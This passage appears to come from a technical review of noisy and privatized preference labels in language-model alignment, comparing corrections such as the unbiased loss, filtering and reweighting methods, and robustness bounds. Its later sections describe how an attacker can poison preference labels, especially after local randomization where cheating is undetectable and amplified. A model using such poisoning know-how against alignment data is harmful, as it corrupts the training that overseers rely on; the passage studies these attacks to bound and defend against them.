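A developer who knew the flipping rule could reverse its effect. In the example, the rule flips 18% of the labels that favor the longer answer and none of those that favor the shorter one, so dividing the observed 45% by 0.82 recovers the original 55%. Natarajan and colleagues' version of the unbiased loss, which allows two different flip rates, makes the same correction for a whole dataset. When the noise isn't deliberate, the rule is usually unknown.

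Dr.DPO's results show that a method for resisting noise can backfire. It performed well when 10% of labels were flipped based on answer length, but at 20% it did worse than both ordinary DPO and random guessing. The model had probably learned to prefer short answers by then, so correct labels for longer answers looked implausible and Dr.DPO gave them less weight.

Nishimori and colleagues describe an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. They treat this as a case of two unequal flip rates, which they prove are equivalent to a single rate. The equivalence holds if the order of the two responses is random and the annotator's errors depend only on that order. For example, an annotator who tends to pick the first response makes errors at the same average rate on every pair. But an annotator who always favours GPT-4 makes errors only on the pairs where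 GPT-3.5 gave the better answer. Their labels never show that GPT-3.5's answer was better, so no choice of loss can recover this information from them.

In randomized response, whether a label is flipped doesn't depend on the text. The same flip rate can do different amounts of damage depending on which pairs are flipped, as Wu also found when swapping 30% of pairs chosen by margin. But developers can reintroduce the dependence on text by removing suspicious labels after the flips.

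### Filtering and reweighting when the rate is unknown

Liang and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of preference data is noise. Their method alternates between training a model and discarding the pairs with the highest loss. They prove that ordinary DPO is poorly suited to this method when preferences are close. With a flip rate of 30% and pairs that split people 60 to 40, DPO's predictions must be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee that a clean label has a lower loss than a flipped one. The model is unlikely to be that accurate partway through training, when pairs are discarded. They therefore use a loss that gives implausible labels less influence, and report that win rates fell by at most 4% with 40% artificial noise.

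Even a perfect filter of this kind distorts the gaps. In the same example, 46% of the labels favour the less popular response after flipping, and about three fifths of those are genuine minority votes. Discarding the whole 46% would turn a 60% preference into a unanimous one.

Filtering also changes the flip rate. In the test by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 40% of labels were flipped. Removing the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, most of which were flipped, would have left a flip rate of about 15%. A developer who then corrected for the original 40% rate would put preferences about three and a half times as far from 50% as they should be.

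GAPO keeps every pair but weights them differently. For each training batch, it temporarily shifts the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. In a test with 20% random flips, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. Most of the pairs it discounts are therefore clean, and *Learning Where It Matters* cautions against using the weights to detect noise. Each training step takes about twice as long as with a simpler method.

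The 2026 optimal-transport paper proposes SelectiveRM, a method for finding labels that disagree with those of similar texts. It matches the model's predictions to the dataset's labels, using a penalty that grows with the distance between the texts and the difference between prediction and label. It matches only a set share of the data and leaves the examples with the highest penalties out of training. The best share was roughly one minus the noise rate, so the developer still needs an estimate of that rate.

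With artificial errors added to the HelpSteer labels, SelectiveRM had a mean squared error of 0.063, compared with 0.080 for a correction based on estimated flip rates and 0.083 for ordinary training. These models learned from ratings of single responses, so the result may not apply to comparisons. According to the paper, the method may fail when errors follow a systematic pattern. If most labels in a dataset favoured short answers by mistake, a correct label for a long one would look like an outlier.

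When the only noise is a deliberate flip at a known rate, these methods have no obvious advantage over the unbiased loss or the corrected likelihood. They are useful when the clean labels themselves contain errors, but they may then also discount genuine minority opinions.

### Tampering before and after the flips

The effect of tampering depends on whether it happens before or after the random flips. Suppose people are evenly split between two responses, and an attacker changes a random 10% of the labels so that they all favour the first. Doing this before the flips raises the first response's share from 50% to 55%. The flips shrink the 5-point increase, and the correction restores it, so the estimate is 55%.

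If the attacker changes labels after the flips, nothing shrinks the extra 5 points, but the correction still divides them by 1 − 2q.

| Privacy budget ε | Estimate if the tampering comes first | Estimate if the flips come first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 55.5% |
| 1 | 55% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 150% |

The local model is especially vulnerable to this because each annotator's own device randomizes the label, and a dishonest annotator can skip that step and send whichever label they like. At ε = 1, a label sent this way has on average 2.2 times the influence of an honest one. The cheating can't be detected from any single label, because an honest device could have sent either answer. Anyone who can edit the stored dataset has the same advantage.

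Several papers prove bounds on the damage. Zhou and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features and that an attacker reads the data before changing up to a share α of the labels. Weng and colleagues first released *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* in December 2025. It covers more general models but a weaker attacker, who can replace each label independently with probability α. The table shows how the part of each bound due to tampering grows, omitting constants and factors for how well the data cover good responses.

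| Result | Tampering before the flips | Tampering after the flips |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, in general | √α | √α / (1 − 2q) |
| Zhou and colleagues, if the features vary in every direction | α | α / (1 − 2q) |
| *SquareχPO* | √α | √(α / (1 − 2q)) |
| Weng and colleagues | α | α / (1 − 2q) |

*SquareχPO* (2025) introduced a training method that replaces the log loss with a squared loss. Weng and colleagues reanalysed the method and found that it does better than the original proof showed. If an attacker changes 1% of labels before the flips, the fraction changed, α, is 0.01 and √α is 0.1. They also show that no method can improve on the new bounds by more than a factor that depends on coverage. Using the method doesn't require knowing α or whether the tampering came before or after the flips.

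They leave open whether the log loss has a similar guarantee, and explain that it is hard to control because it has no upper bound. The ordinary and unbiased log losses both lack one, but the corrected-likelihood loss can't exceed −log q. A proof may therefore be easier to find for it, although nobody seems to have published one.

Zhou and colleagues also tested both orders on GPT-2 Large, using the unbiased loss and tampering that reversed 10% of the preferences. At ε = 1, the trained model beat its starting point 69.6% of the time when the tampering came first and 65.4% when the flips came first. At ε = 0.5, the figures were 64.4% and 58.6%. With five seeds per setting, the first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second is less likely to be.

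Their procedure lets us calculate how much signal the attacker left. When the tampering came first, 80% of the original signal remained after the correction at both budgets. When the flips came first, 68% remained at ε = 1 and 49% at ε = 0.5. The theory therefore predicts the larger difference between the two orders at the stricter budget.

Collecting more labels reduces random error but not the error from tampering if the attacker controls a fixed share α of the labels. For an evenly split pair, tampering after the flips causes a larger error than chance does once there are more than about 1/α² labels, or 10,000 if the attacker controls 1%. This threshold is the same at every flip rate because the correction magnifies both errors equally. If the tampering happens before the flips, the correction magnifies only the random error, and at ε = 1 the threshold for an attacker who controls 1% rises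 to about 47,000 labels.
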